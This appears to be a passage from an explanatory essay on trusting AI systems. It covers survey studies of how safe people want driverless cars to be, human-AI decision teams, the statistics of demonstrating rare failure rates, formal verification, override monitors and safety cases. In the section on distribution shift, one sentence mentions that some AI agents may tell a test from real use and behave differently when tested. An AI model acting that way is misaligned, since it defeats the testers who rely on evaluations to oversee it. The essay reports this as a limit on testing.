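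The second study avoided this problem by asking 896 Americans what share of drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, although only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver. Again, people who rated their own driving more highly set a higher standard, and most standards were higher for the car than for a human. The exception was at the bottom of the scale, where 19 people would ride in a self-driving car that was among the worst 1% of drivers, but only one would accept such a human driver. Shariff and colleagues suspect that the 19 were enthusiasts.

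The second study's wording may have confused people. It explained "50% safer" as half the lifetime risk of dying in a crash, then asked for an answer as a share of drivers, which is a different quantity. A car that is safer than 50% of drivers could have far more or far fewer than half the average driver's crashes, depending on how crashes are spread among drivers.

The third study tested whether people set a high standard for self-driving cars because they think highly of their own driving. Half of the 1,925 online participants read that people tend to think themselves better than average, with driving as one of the examples. On average, they put themselves at the 61st percentile of safety, compared with the 73rd for people who hadn't read it. They also set a lower standard for a human driver. But their standard for a self-driving car was nearly the same, and the small difference could easily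 have been due to chance. Across both groups, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

So in the first two studies, self-regard and strictness are linked, but probably not because one simply causes the other, at least for cars. People who tend to give high ratings may have done so on both questions. Or people may compare a hired driver with themselves but judge a car by some other standard. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the extra 11 points were only a margin for doubt about how safe the car was.

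Shariff and colleagues see a practical obstacle to the early launch that Kalra and Groves favoured. If only about one person in nine would ride in the first cars, adoption could be slow. That figure comes from answers to a hypothetical question, though, and Shariff and colleagues note that people often relax quickly once they are in the car.

### Betrayal by a safety device

Shariff and colleagues think advertising driverless cars as lifesavers could make matters worse. They cite experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff on betrayal aversion, a particularly strong dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect you. Participants awarded fire victims more damages when a smoke alarm had caused the fire than when a refrigerator had. Some also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself.

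Out of 10,000 people, the first vaccine leaves 200 unprotected. The second leaves 100 unprotected and harms 1. If being harmed by the vaccine is *k* times as bad as being unprotected, the first is the better choice only when

200 < 100 + *k*,

or when *k* is more than 100. For a rare disease it might be, since most unprotected people would never catch it. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, people who choose the first vaccine accept nearly twice the risk to avoid being hurt by their own protection.

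A driverless car that hits somebody may provoke the same feeling, especially if its maker promised to end road deaths. Shariff and colleagues didn't test this, and they didn't mention broken promises to participants in their own studies. If they are right, a company that advertises its cars as convenient might face less anger after a crash than one that advertises them as safe, even if both have the same accident record.

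### Late errors, severe errors and blame

People can judge two systems differently even when both make the same number of mistakes. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people work through 14 images with an AI classifier. Some played military staff looking for security risks, and others played social-media moderators protecting children. The classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image in every group except the error-free ones. The mistake was either minor or severe, and it came first, last or at a random point.

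On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.03 after a severe mistake and 3.27 after a minor one. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last. "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one," wrote one participant. Others who saw a mistake at the start said their trust grew as the correct answers accumulated.

If the classifier isn't changing, a mistake on the last image is no better evidence of its error rate than a mistake on the first. With 14 images, there is little reason to think a late failure means something has broken, though it could. Freel and colleagues worry that a company could exploit this by arranging a demonstration to end well.

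They also conclude that timing and severity matter more in the military setting, because individual groups differed significantly only there. This evidence is weak, since each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people and the overall analysis found no significant effect of the setting. The combined effect of timing and severity was also no longer significant when they left out the groups that saw no mistake. The study covered only false alarms, and people may react quite differently to a missed threat.

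Blame depends on who was in charge. *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 988 British adults, matched to the population by age, gender and race, about air traffic control and driving. Participants read about one of three arrangements: a person doing the job with AI as a tool, an AI trainee acting under a human supervisor, or an AI manager controlling everything.

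People trusted the human more in all three. On a scale from 1 to 10, the difference averaged 2.5 points in air traffic control and 1.8 in driving. They usually blamed the AI more for a failure, but in the trainee arrangement they put more of the blame on the human, who had failed to step in. Engineers designing supervised systems could therefore be putting the supervisor in a position to be blamed for a mistake that she had only seconds to catch.

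Participants also read that the fault behind the failure had been fixed, and rated their trust again. In the tool arrangement for air traffic control, trust in the human fell from about 8.8 to 7.3 and trust in the AI from about 6.3 to 5.0. Trust in a human controller after a failure was still higher than trust in an AI before one. Mei and colleagues describe the losses of trust inconsistently, once as larger for humans and once as larger for AI. Judging by their regression figures, trust seems to have fallen about 0.2 points more for humans in air traffic control and about 0.2 points more for AI in driving. The study therefore doesn't clearly repeat Dietvorst's finding that people punish machines more for the same mistake.

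It also can't show that people apply a stricter standard to machines, because participants saw no error rates, and people in a smaller companion survey rated human controllers as more capable than AI (8.4 versus 6.7).

### Does opacity bother people?

In *Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Anne-Marie Nussberger and co-authors tested how much people value being able to understand an AI's decisions (interpretability), using seven studies with 2,475 participants. People liked interpretable systems across a wide range of uses, and thought interpretability more important when the stakes were high or the system was distributing something scarce. But when they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they put accuracy first, especially in those same cases.

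This suggests that many people would choose Hinton's AI surgeon for its higher cure rate, although most replies to his tweet opposed the machine. But the studies measured preferences between systems described to participants, and someone facing a real operation might find an unexplained decision harder to accept.

People may also think they understand doctors better than they do. In *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge asked people to rate how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm decides whether a mark on the skin is cancer. Participants then had to explain the process and rate their understanding again. Explaining lowered the ratings in both cases, but more for the doctor.

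In later experiments by the same team, people's feeling that they understood doctors better than algorithms helped explain why they preferred doctors. A brief explanation of how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it, and an advertisement for a skin-cancer app attracted more clicks when it included one. These results weaken the complaint that machines are uniquely mysterious. But the explanations didn't show whether the algorithm was right about a particular mole, and a company could write an equally reassuring one for a bad algorithm.

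### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Explanations make an opaque AI system safer only if they help people reject its wrong answers while still accepting its right ones. An explanation that leads people to accept more of both makes the system more persuasive without making them better at supervising it.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and co-authors tested how AI models, with and without explanations, affected the diagnoses of 457 American clinicians. The clinicians read case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help they were right 73% of the time. A sound AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it came with a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. The researchers deliberately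 biased other models, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients over a certain age. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding the heat map reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but this improvement could have been due to chance.

Most of the harm remained even though the clinicians could see heat maps of what had influenced the model's output. Doctors could dispute the asthma rule in the pneumonia project because it was in words, but a heat map doesn't show how the highlighted part affected the output, so the clinician has to guess.

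Written explanations aren't necessarily better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and co-authors had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

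In both of those exceptions, people had something they could check. Helena Vasconcelos and co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 2023 after having people solve mazes with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. When checking was nearly as much work as solving, people skipped it and accepted the answer. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, similarly suggest that explanations help mainly when people can interpret them and see how they relate to the task.

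Anyone can check a proposed path through a maze by tracing it to see whether it reaches the exit, but many dangerous tasks don't allow such an easy check. A doctor, for example, may not find out for years whether a cancer prognosis was right. Explanations are therefore likely to be least useful for supervision in some of the cases where people want them most.

### Two imperfect checks

A supervisor who misses a lot can still be useful if she and the machine miss different things. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses this point to object to a laboratory safety benchmark, whose developers had called current AI models unsafe for laboratories because none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that the models would work alongside people, who get tired and also overlook things.

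Suppose a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. If their misses are independent, both miss

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06,

or 6%. Adding a checker that is worse than the human cuts the number of missed hazards by more than two-thirds. With a tired researcher who misses half of all hazards, the same AI brings the figure down from 50% to 15%.

The calculation assumes that the researcher is as alert to hazards the AI has missed as to any others. Automation bias makes this doubtful, because when the software gives no warning, a person may assume that all is well and look less carefully. Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI, and calls this the most dangerous situation, but thinks they remain largely uncorrelated as long as the AI only advises or audits. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were receiving advice, and a biased model still led them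 to repeat its mistakes.

It is simple to add this to the arithmetic. Let *c* be the share of the AI's missed hazards that the researcher misses too. Let *d* be the share of correct warnings that she dismisses when she hadn't noticed the hazard herself. The two of them then miss

0.30*c* + 0.70 × 0.20 × *d*

of all hazards. The first term grows when she relies on the AI too much, and the second when she relies on it too little.

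| Researcher misses, of the hazards the AI missed | Researcher dismisses, of the correct warnings she needed | Hazards missed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | None | 6% |
| 20% (independent) | 50% | 13% |
| 50% | None | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 22% |

In the last row, the pair misses more hazards than the researcher would alone. Even if she heeds every warning, the benefit disappears once she misses two-thirds of the hazards the AI missed, since two-thirds of 30% is 20%. The percentages in the first two columns are invented, and the real ones will vary between workplaces.

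A person and an AI can miss the same hazards without any bias, because some hazards are hard for everyone to detect. For example, a radiologist and a network may both miss a faint shadow on a scan. False alarms also add up, so if a person wrongly flags 5% of safe situations and an AI wrongly flags 10%, about 14.5% of safe situations will get at least one false alarm. Radpour treats false alarms as a nuisance compared with missed hazards, but people who hear many of them are likely to start ignoring true alarms, which increases *d*.

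One way to keep the two judgements independent is to have the researcher record hers before seeing the AI's. She then has to do the whole job herself, so the AI saves her no time. The 6% miss rate is for the researcher and the AI together. The AI alone would miss 30%, so the 6% figure doesn't justify removing the researcher.

### Why the pair often does worse than the machine

The arithmetic above works for hazards because either party can raise the alarm. In many other decisions, such as when a doctor and a machine recommend different treatments, somebody has to choose between them.

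If Hinton's figures are the chance that each makes the right decision, 90% for the machine and 80% for the human, and their errors are independent, then the machine alone is right in 18% of cases and the human alone in 8%. The choice between them matters only in these 26% of cases. Both are right in another 72%. If the human has the final say and picks a side at random, the pair is right 72% + 13% = 85% of the time, which is better than the human alone but worse than the machine alone. To beat the machine, she has to pick the right side in more than 18 of every 26 cases where the choice matters, or about 69%, which is the share she would get right by always following the machine.

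Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better partner alone when that partner was the AI, and better when it was the human. It also did worse in tasks that involved making a decision than in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Explanations from the AI made no reliable difference.

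These are averages over many kinds of task, mostly from experiments where people had little time to learn the machine's weaknesses. A surgeon who works with the same system for years might learn when to overrule it. But the results are evidence against the common assumption that giving a person the final say necessarily makes a good system safer. If the machine is better than its supervisor, her corrections will do harm on balance unless she can tell when it is wrong.

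Later work has not overturned this. Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This large improvement is over doctors working alone, a comparison in which Vaccaro's team also found a benefit. The study doesn't show whether the AI would have made more or fewer errors by itself. Baeza-Yates prefers a human surgeon with AI support. That may therefore be the best of the three options while the human is the better surgeon, but it may no longer be the best if the machine becomes clearly better.

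### What people say and what they do

Researchers often use ratings of trust to measure reliance, but several of these experiments suggest that such ratings are a poor substitute. In the first study of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, letting people make small adjustments raised the share who used the model from 32% to 76%. Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable difference between the groups in how much confidence they said they had in the model, so the ratings alone would not have revealed the effect.

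People's behaviour can also change less than their stated trust in AI. Of the six studies of trust in AI under risk that Fike and colleagues reviewed, only one, by Artur Klingbeil and co-authors, deliberately exposed people to AI errors and then measured their behaviour. Trust ratings fell after the errors, but people kept following the AI's advice more than the fall would suggest. In another of the six, people said they trusted AI less than a human adviser when the risk was high, but changed their behaviour only partly. Six studies are few, and none formally checked whether reliance kept pace with the system's accuracy over time.

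Trust ratings can help predict whether people will rely on a machine. In Dietvorst's first experiments, people who were more confident in the model than in the human were more likely to bet on the model. But ratings leave out much of what determines reliance, such as whether the person can adjust the machine, how much work it would take to check, and whether the alternative is her own judgement.

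The same person can rely too little on one machine and too much on another. A doctor may refuse a better system because she saw it fail once, then accept wrong answers from a system already installed on her ward because checking each one takes too long. To find out which is happening, a hospital could add test cases with known answers to routine work, including some that the software gets wrong, and count how often staff overrule it when they should and when they shouldn't. Asking staff how much they trust the software can't show this.

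## How much testing would show near-perfect reliability?

Test cases with known answers also measure the software itself. If it gets every one right, the hospital can calculate the highest error rate that is still plausible. The hospital can't conclude that the software never errs, because a system that errs rarely will usually pass a short test.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is

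(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A clean run becomes less likely as *p* rises. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. To find it, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which leaves

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, *n* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be less than 5%.

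Three hundred correct diagnoses in a row therefore support an error rate below 1%. A rate below 0.1% requires 3,000, and a rate below one in a million requires 3 million. A single mistake among the 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Finding no failures is weak evidence of reliability if the testers could easily have missed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked before drawing conclusions from "no events". If the people checking a system notice only half of its failures, the upper bound on its failure rate doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

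### How far a car must drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet has driven nearly 275 million miles.

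That is the minimum a company would need, since it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to have an 80% chance of showing a real 20% improvement on human drivers.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no events, to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
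| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The 100-car fleet would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Showing an improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from killing anyone, and that 100 cars could drive the required million or so miles in a year. This method works if self-driving cars have the same mix of minor and deadly crashes as human drivers, who have about 174 reported crashes for every death. Self-driving cars that crashed half as often, with one in 50 crashes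 fatal, would look twice as safe but kill about 75% more people.

### How uncertainty becomes a margin

Driverless cars do crash, so in practice a regulator has to compare two counts. Suppose human drivers would average 10 crashes over the distance a machine has driven. A machine that was exactly as safe would sometimes have only 6 or 7, by luck. If crashes are independent and the average is λ, the chance of exactly *k* crashes is

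e^(−λ) λᵏ / *k*!

With λ = 10, the chance of 4 or fewer crashes is 2.9%, and the chance of 5 or fewer is 6.7%, which is over the 5% cutoff. The machine must therefore have no more than 4 crashes to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than people. The same calculation gives the limits for longer distances. The last column below shows how much safer the machine must actually be to have an 80% chance of staying within the limit.

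| Crashes human drivers would average | Most the machine can have | Real improvement needed to pass 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 93% |
| 10 | 4 | 69% |
| 100 | 83 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 947 | 8% |

The first row applies the rule of three again. A machine with half the human crash rate would be more likely to fail the second row's test than to pass it.

The demand for superhuman reliability is thus partly a demand for proof. If the evidence covers too few miles, a regulator who follows the expected-harm rule, and so is willing to license any machine that is safer than people, could still reject every machine that isn't about three times as safe. With a hundred times as many miles, an 8% improvement would usually be enough.

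Doubt about the evidence can't explain every safety margin that people ask for. Liu and colleagues presented death rates as facts to their Chinese and South Korean respondents, who still wanted fewer deaths from self-driving cars than from human drivers.

A large safety improvement also takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a small one. On the same assumptions, if a car causes a fifth as many deaths as human drivers, about 640 million miles of driving would give a better than 80% chance of showing that it is safer than they are, compared with 11 billion miles for a car that is 20% safer. Showing that the first car is five times as safe, rather than just safer, would take more miles.

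These figures make the test look a little easier than it is, because they are calculated as if the human rate were known. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official records miss 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries. The human death rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles, so a machine that beats today's drivers may not beat drivers ten years from now.

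The 95% is a convention too, and where delay is very costly, insisting on it could kill more people than it protects.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators allow fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for an aircraft's critical systems. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to support that figure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. A thousand units running side by side would take 340 years.

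The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a critical system that met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered whether engineers could reach the target without very long tests. One idea was to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. They used data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet an aviation target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

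Another idea was to have three teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program, they found that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

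Testing can't easily rule out such joint failures either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, we would expect about three joint failures in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were one in 10 million hours, more than 300 times worse, a century of testing would still have about a 90% chance of showing no joint failures. The same doubt applies to neural networks that engineers train separately on similar data and use to check one another.

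Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so an hour's flying takes about an hour to test. But if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect to reach the aviation range in 1.3 years. Reading scans comes closer to this case than flying does, because a computer can work through stored images very fast. However, testers need to know the right answer for each image, and no hospital has billions of scans with confirmed diagnoses.

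Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They showed that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, then sees it run for some time without failing, should give it only a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program even a 50:50 chance of another billion.

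Repairs improve reliability less and less as testing goes on, because testing tends to find the faults that show up often and leave the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these faults hardly improves the program, and a careless repair can make it much worse.

Testing can support claims of moderate reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stand by their earlier message but object when readers attribute a fixed numerical limit to them. How much anyone can show depends on the system and the budget. Faster computers had made huge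 simulated tests practical by then, which shifted much of the doubt from the number of tests to the simulator and the program that decides which answers are correct.

Both 1993 papers were about software that people had written and could read. Learned models are no easier to test, and their makers have no readable code to check when testing isn't enough.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculations so far depend on the trials being independent, the system staying the same, and the test conditions resembling those in actual use. Engineers can rarely count on all three.

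Rare events undermine the assumption that each test mile is an independent trial. A million miles driven in one sunny month are closer to a single observation of good weather than to a million separate trials. If the main danger is a power cut that darkens traffic lights, the relevant sample size is the number of power cuts the fleet has driven through. After ten power cuts without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a serious failure is about 26% per power cut, however many ordinary miles the cars have driven.

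Each software update changes the system, so strictly the mileage count goes back to zero. A company that drives 5 million miles a month and releases new software every month never has more than 5 million miles for the version on the road. Few people would discard the earlier record entirely, but to carry it over, the company needs a reason to think the update has done no harm. That is hard to show for a learned model, because retraining can change it in unpredictable ways.

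A test can understate the error rate if conditions in use differ from those in the test, a problem called distribution shift. If a driving system completes 10,000 trials without an error, but only 100 of them take place at night, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the overall error rate and 3% on the rate at night. If customers then do 30% of their driving at night, the overall error rate could be about 0.9%, thirty times the overall bound from the test. Testers can correct for this by sampling more heavily from conditions they know are rare in the test but common in use. They can't do this for conditions nobody thought to list. More sampling also won't help if a system can tell a test from real use, as some AI agents may be able to, and behaves differently in the test.

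### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove something about all of a system's behaviour, whereas testing only samples it. To verify a neural network, engineers write the property they want in mathematical form, such as "for every position and speed in this range, the network never advises turning towards the other aircraft". They translate the network into equations, add the claim that the property fails somewhere, and have a program called a solver search for a solution. Any solution it finds is a concrete example of the failure. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the property holds for every input in the range.

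Guy Katz and co-authors did this in 2017 for neural networks built to help aircraft avoid collisions. The networks had only 300 neurons each. In this common type of network, each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so 300 of them have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. A good solver eliminates enormous numbers of combinations at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth in computing time in the worst case. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Levy and Perl add that the solver needs the network's full design and parameters, which companies often keep secret.

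Specifying which inputs to verify may be a bigger obstacle than the network's size. An engineer can specify a range of aircraft positions with a few numbers, but nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. For a system that relies on a camera, verifiers usually have to settle for proving a narrower property, such as that small changes to one particular photograph don't change the answer.

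A proof also depends on a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary software. A collision-avoidance network could satisfy every property its engineers proved and still steer into another aircraft because a sensor gave the wrong distance. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that verification is feasible only if engineers design the system for it from the start, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to verify a large model after training.

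### A statistical certificate for closed boxes

Levy and Perl propose a method that needs no access to the inside of the system. A public authority would first decide the highest failure probability it will accept and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then estimate the failure probability as follows:

1. Take one input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and make many copies with random disturbances up to the agreed size.
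2. Run the copies through the network, and for each one record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula and check again.
4. Use the curve's average and spread to calculate how often a disturbance would push a wrong answer over a set threshold.
5. Repeat this for a random selection of inputs from the same category, average the results, and add a margin for sampling error.

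The curve is attractive because the developer can estimate the probability of a failure without waiting for one. Even if the scores cluster far below the threshold, the formula for the normal distribution gives a probability of exceeding it, however small.

Levy and Perl report an earlier comparison with a slower program that could calculate exact answers for the 300-neuron aircraft networks. The estimates were within 1% of the exact answers and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. When researchers tried the method on language models with typing errors in the text, the scores often failed the normality check. The estimates were still close (94.44% against a true 94.61% in one case), but the method gives no formal guarantee when the scores aren't normal. The developer must then either find a narrower set of disturbances that gives normal scores or try every possible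 disturbance, which is rarely feasible.

The agreement within 1% is encouraging for common failures, but it is little evidence about very rare ones. If the 1% is one percentage point, as the language-model figures suggest, the error could be ten million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

The rate of rare failures depends on the far end of the curve, where the developer has no data. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the threshold has to be about six standard deviations above the average score. If the true spread is 10% wider than estimated, the true failure rate is about 25 times the estimated rate.

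A bigger worry is that the curve may not hold for rare disturbances. Suppose the scores follow it perfectly except that one disturbance in a million, perhaps glare at a particular angle, makes the network miss the pedestrian entirely. A sample of 10,000 disturbances would have a 99% chance of missing that one. The scores would then pass the check, and the calculation could give a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is one in a million. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

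The margin for sampling error creates a problem of its own. Levy and Perl use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the distribution. It guarantees with confidence 1 − α that an average over *n* samples is no more than *t* too low if

*n* ≥ ln(1/α) / (2*t*²).

To certify a failure rate of one in a billion, *t* can't be larger than one in a billion. At 99% confidence, that requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer processing a million images a second would take more than 70,000 years to process them once. Levy and Perl note that developers can use the formula to calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give this figure. Plain testing would need about 4.6 billion trials without a failure to support the same claim, which is still too many for most purposes.

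Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system and the one-in-a-billion target, but report no measurements for this example. The procedure measures how stable the network's correct answers are. It starts only from inputs the network gets right, so the certificate would leave out any pedestrian the network misses in an undisturbed photograph. The developer has to measure accuracy separately.

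The proposal has merits for more modest targets. An authority would have to state an acceptable failure rate before seeing the results, and an independent laboratory could repeat the test. Because the procedure is automatic, the developer could also rerun it after every update.

### Using what is already known

Nobody has to begin from ignorance. A company may have years of experience with a previous version, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to count it. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, an observer's initial belief about a failure rate takes the form of two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act roughly like *a* failures in *b* hours of earlier experience. After *t* more hours without a failure, the expected failure rate is

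*a* / (*b* + *t*).

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1,000 hours, another 9,000 hours without a failure reduce the expected rate from one in 1,000 hours to one in 10,000. But if *b* is a million hours, the same 9,000 hours reduce it by less than 1%. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the initial belief, so the observer needs a very good reason for that belief.

A developer's good record is a weaker reason to trust its next product than it seems. Suppose a company has used the same method for ten products, and all ten reached the required reliability. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next product will succeed is 11/12, or about 92%. That is reassuring for a phone app but not for a flight-control system, which would have an 8% chance of falling short. The estimate also assumes that the new product is like the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody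 has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure this for two learned models.

Expert opinion is subject to the same limit. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect it to remain part of such judgements, and want engineers to treat their confidence in a claim as formally as the claim itself. A short calculation shows why. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses and has no idea what happens if she is wrong. In the worst case, it then fails every time. The probability of failure on the next use could be as high as

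0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1%. Almost all of that comes from her 1% doubt, so improving the claimed rate to one in a million would change almost nothing. She would do better to find evidence that reduces the doubt.

### A simple monitor that can override

Engineers can also avoid having to prove the learned component reliable by adding a much simpler program that can block its commands before they reach the machinery. For example, a neural network might set a drug pump's doses, while a few lines of ordinary code block any dose above a fixed maximum and call a nurse. The engineers can read those lines, test them thoroughly and perhaps prove them correct. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping such monitors as independent as possible of the main control system.

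If the network orders a dangerous dose once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such order in 10,000, and the two failures are independent, a dangerous dose gets through once in

10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million

hours. Testers could support each of the two figures with about 30,000 clean hours or trials, whereas testing the combination directly would take 300 million hours.

This estimate holds only if the failures are independent, as was true for the three voting programs. If 1% of the dangerous orders happen because a faulty sensor misreports the patient's weight, and the monitor uses the same sensor to work out the maximum dose, it will miss all of those. A dangerous dose then gets through about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as it would if the failures were independent. The monitor needs its own sensor, or a limit that doesn't depend on weight.

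Levy and Perl describe a different kind of monitor, which detects conditions the certificate doesn't cover, such as extreme weather, and moves the vehicle into the safest state it can reach. This is a sensible way to handle distribution shift if someone can define the boundary of the covered conditions. Darkness is easy to detect, but a simple program may fail to detect that a situation is new to the network.

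Some tasks also have no safe way to stop. A car can usually pull over and a pump can sound an alarm, but an aircraft has to keep flying and a surgical robot can't leave an artery open. The monitor needs a fallback, such as a simpler autopilot or a surgeon ready to take over, and its designers have to test that too. Some hazards are also hard to reduce to a rule. A maximum dose is easy to program, but a rule against cutting the wrong duct requires recognising the duct, which may take another neural network.

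### Safety cases

Each kind of evidence has gaps, so developers of dangerous systems often combine several kinds in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) first calls for an explicit claim of dependability, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. The developer then divides that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence.

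For a driverless car, the main claim might be that on mapped roads in daylight it causes fewer deaths per mile than sober people driving similar cars. An outline of the case could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The learned driver seldom makes a dangerous error | Test miles, simulation, tests with disturbed images | An update, or a simulator that leaves something out |
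| A monitor stops the car when it does | Proof of the monitor's code, tests with deliberate faults | A sensor that both of them use |
| The car refuses to drive in the dark or off the map | Tests at dusk and at the edge of the map | Conditions that nobody listed |
| The human death rate is right for these roads and cars | Crash records for the same streets | Missing reports, or too few deaths to count |

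The last column is the most useful to a regulator, who can look for the weakest row and ask for more evidence there. It also shows which rows an update puts in doubt. If the learned driver gets new software, the first row needs new evidence, but the monitor's proof may still hold as long as the monitor's code, sensors and assumptions about the car stay the same.

A long argument can look stronger than it is. If it depends on four claims, and an assessor is 95% sure of each one independently, she should be only about 81% sure that all four hold. Extra evidence helps most when it supports the same claim in a different way. For example, good simulation results and a clean test drive together support a claim more strongly than either does alone, unless the engineers used the same inaccurate map for both.

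Littlewood and Strigini expected such combinations to justify somewhat stronger claims than testing alone, but not a claimed failure rate anywhere near one in a billion hours. They also complained that people usually combine the evidence informally and with little rigour. A regulator might reasonably accept a good safety case for a small trial with a working fallback, then require the developer to replace the case's assumptions with driving records before expanding the fleet.

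## What the records of driverless cars and autonomous diagnosis show

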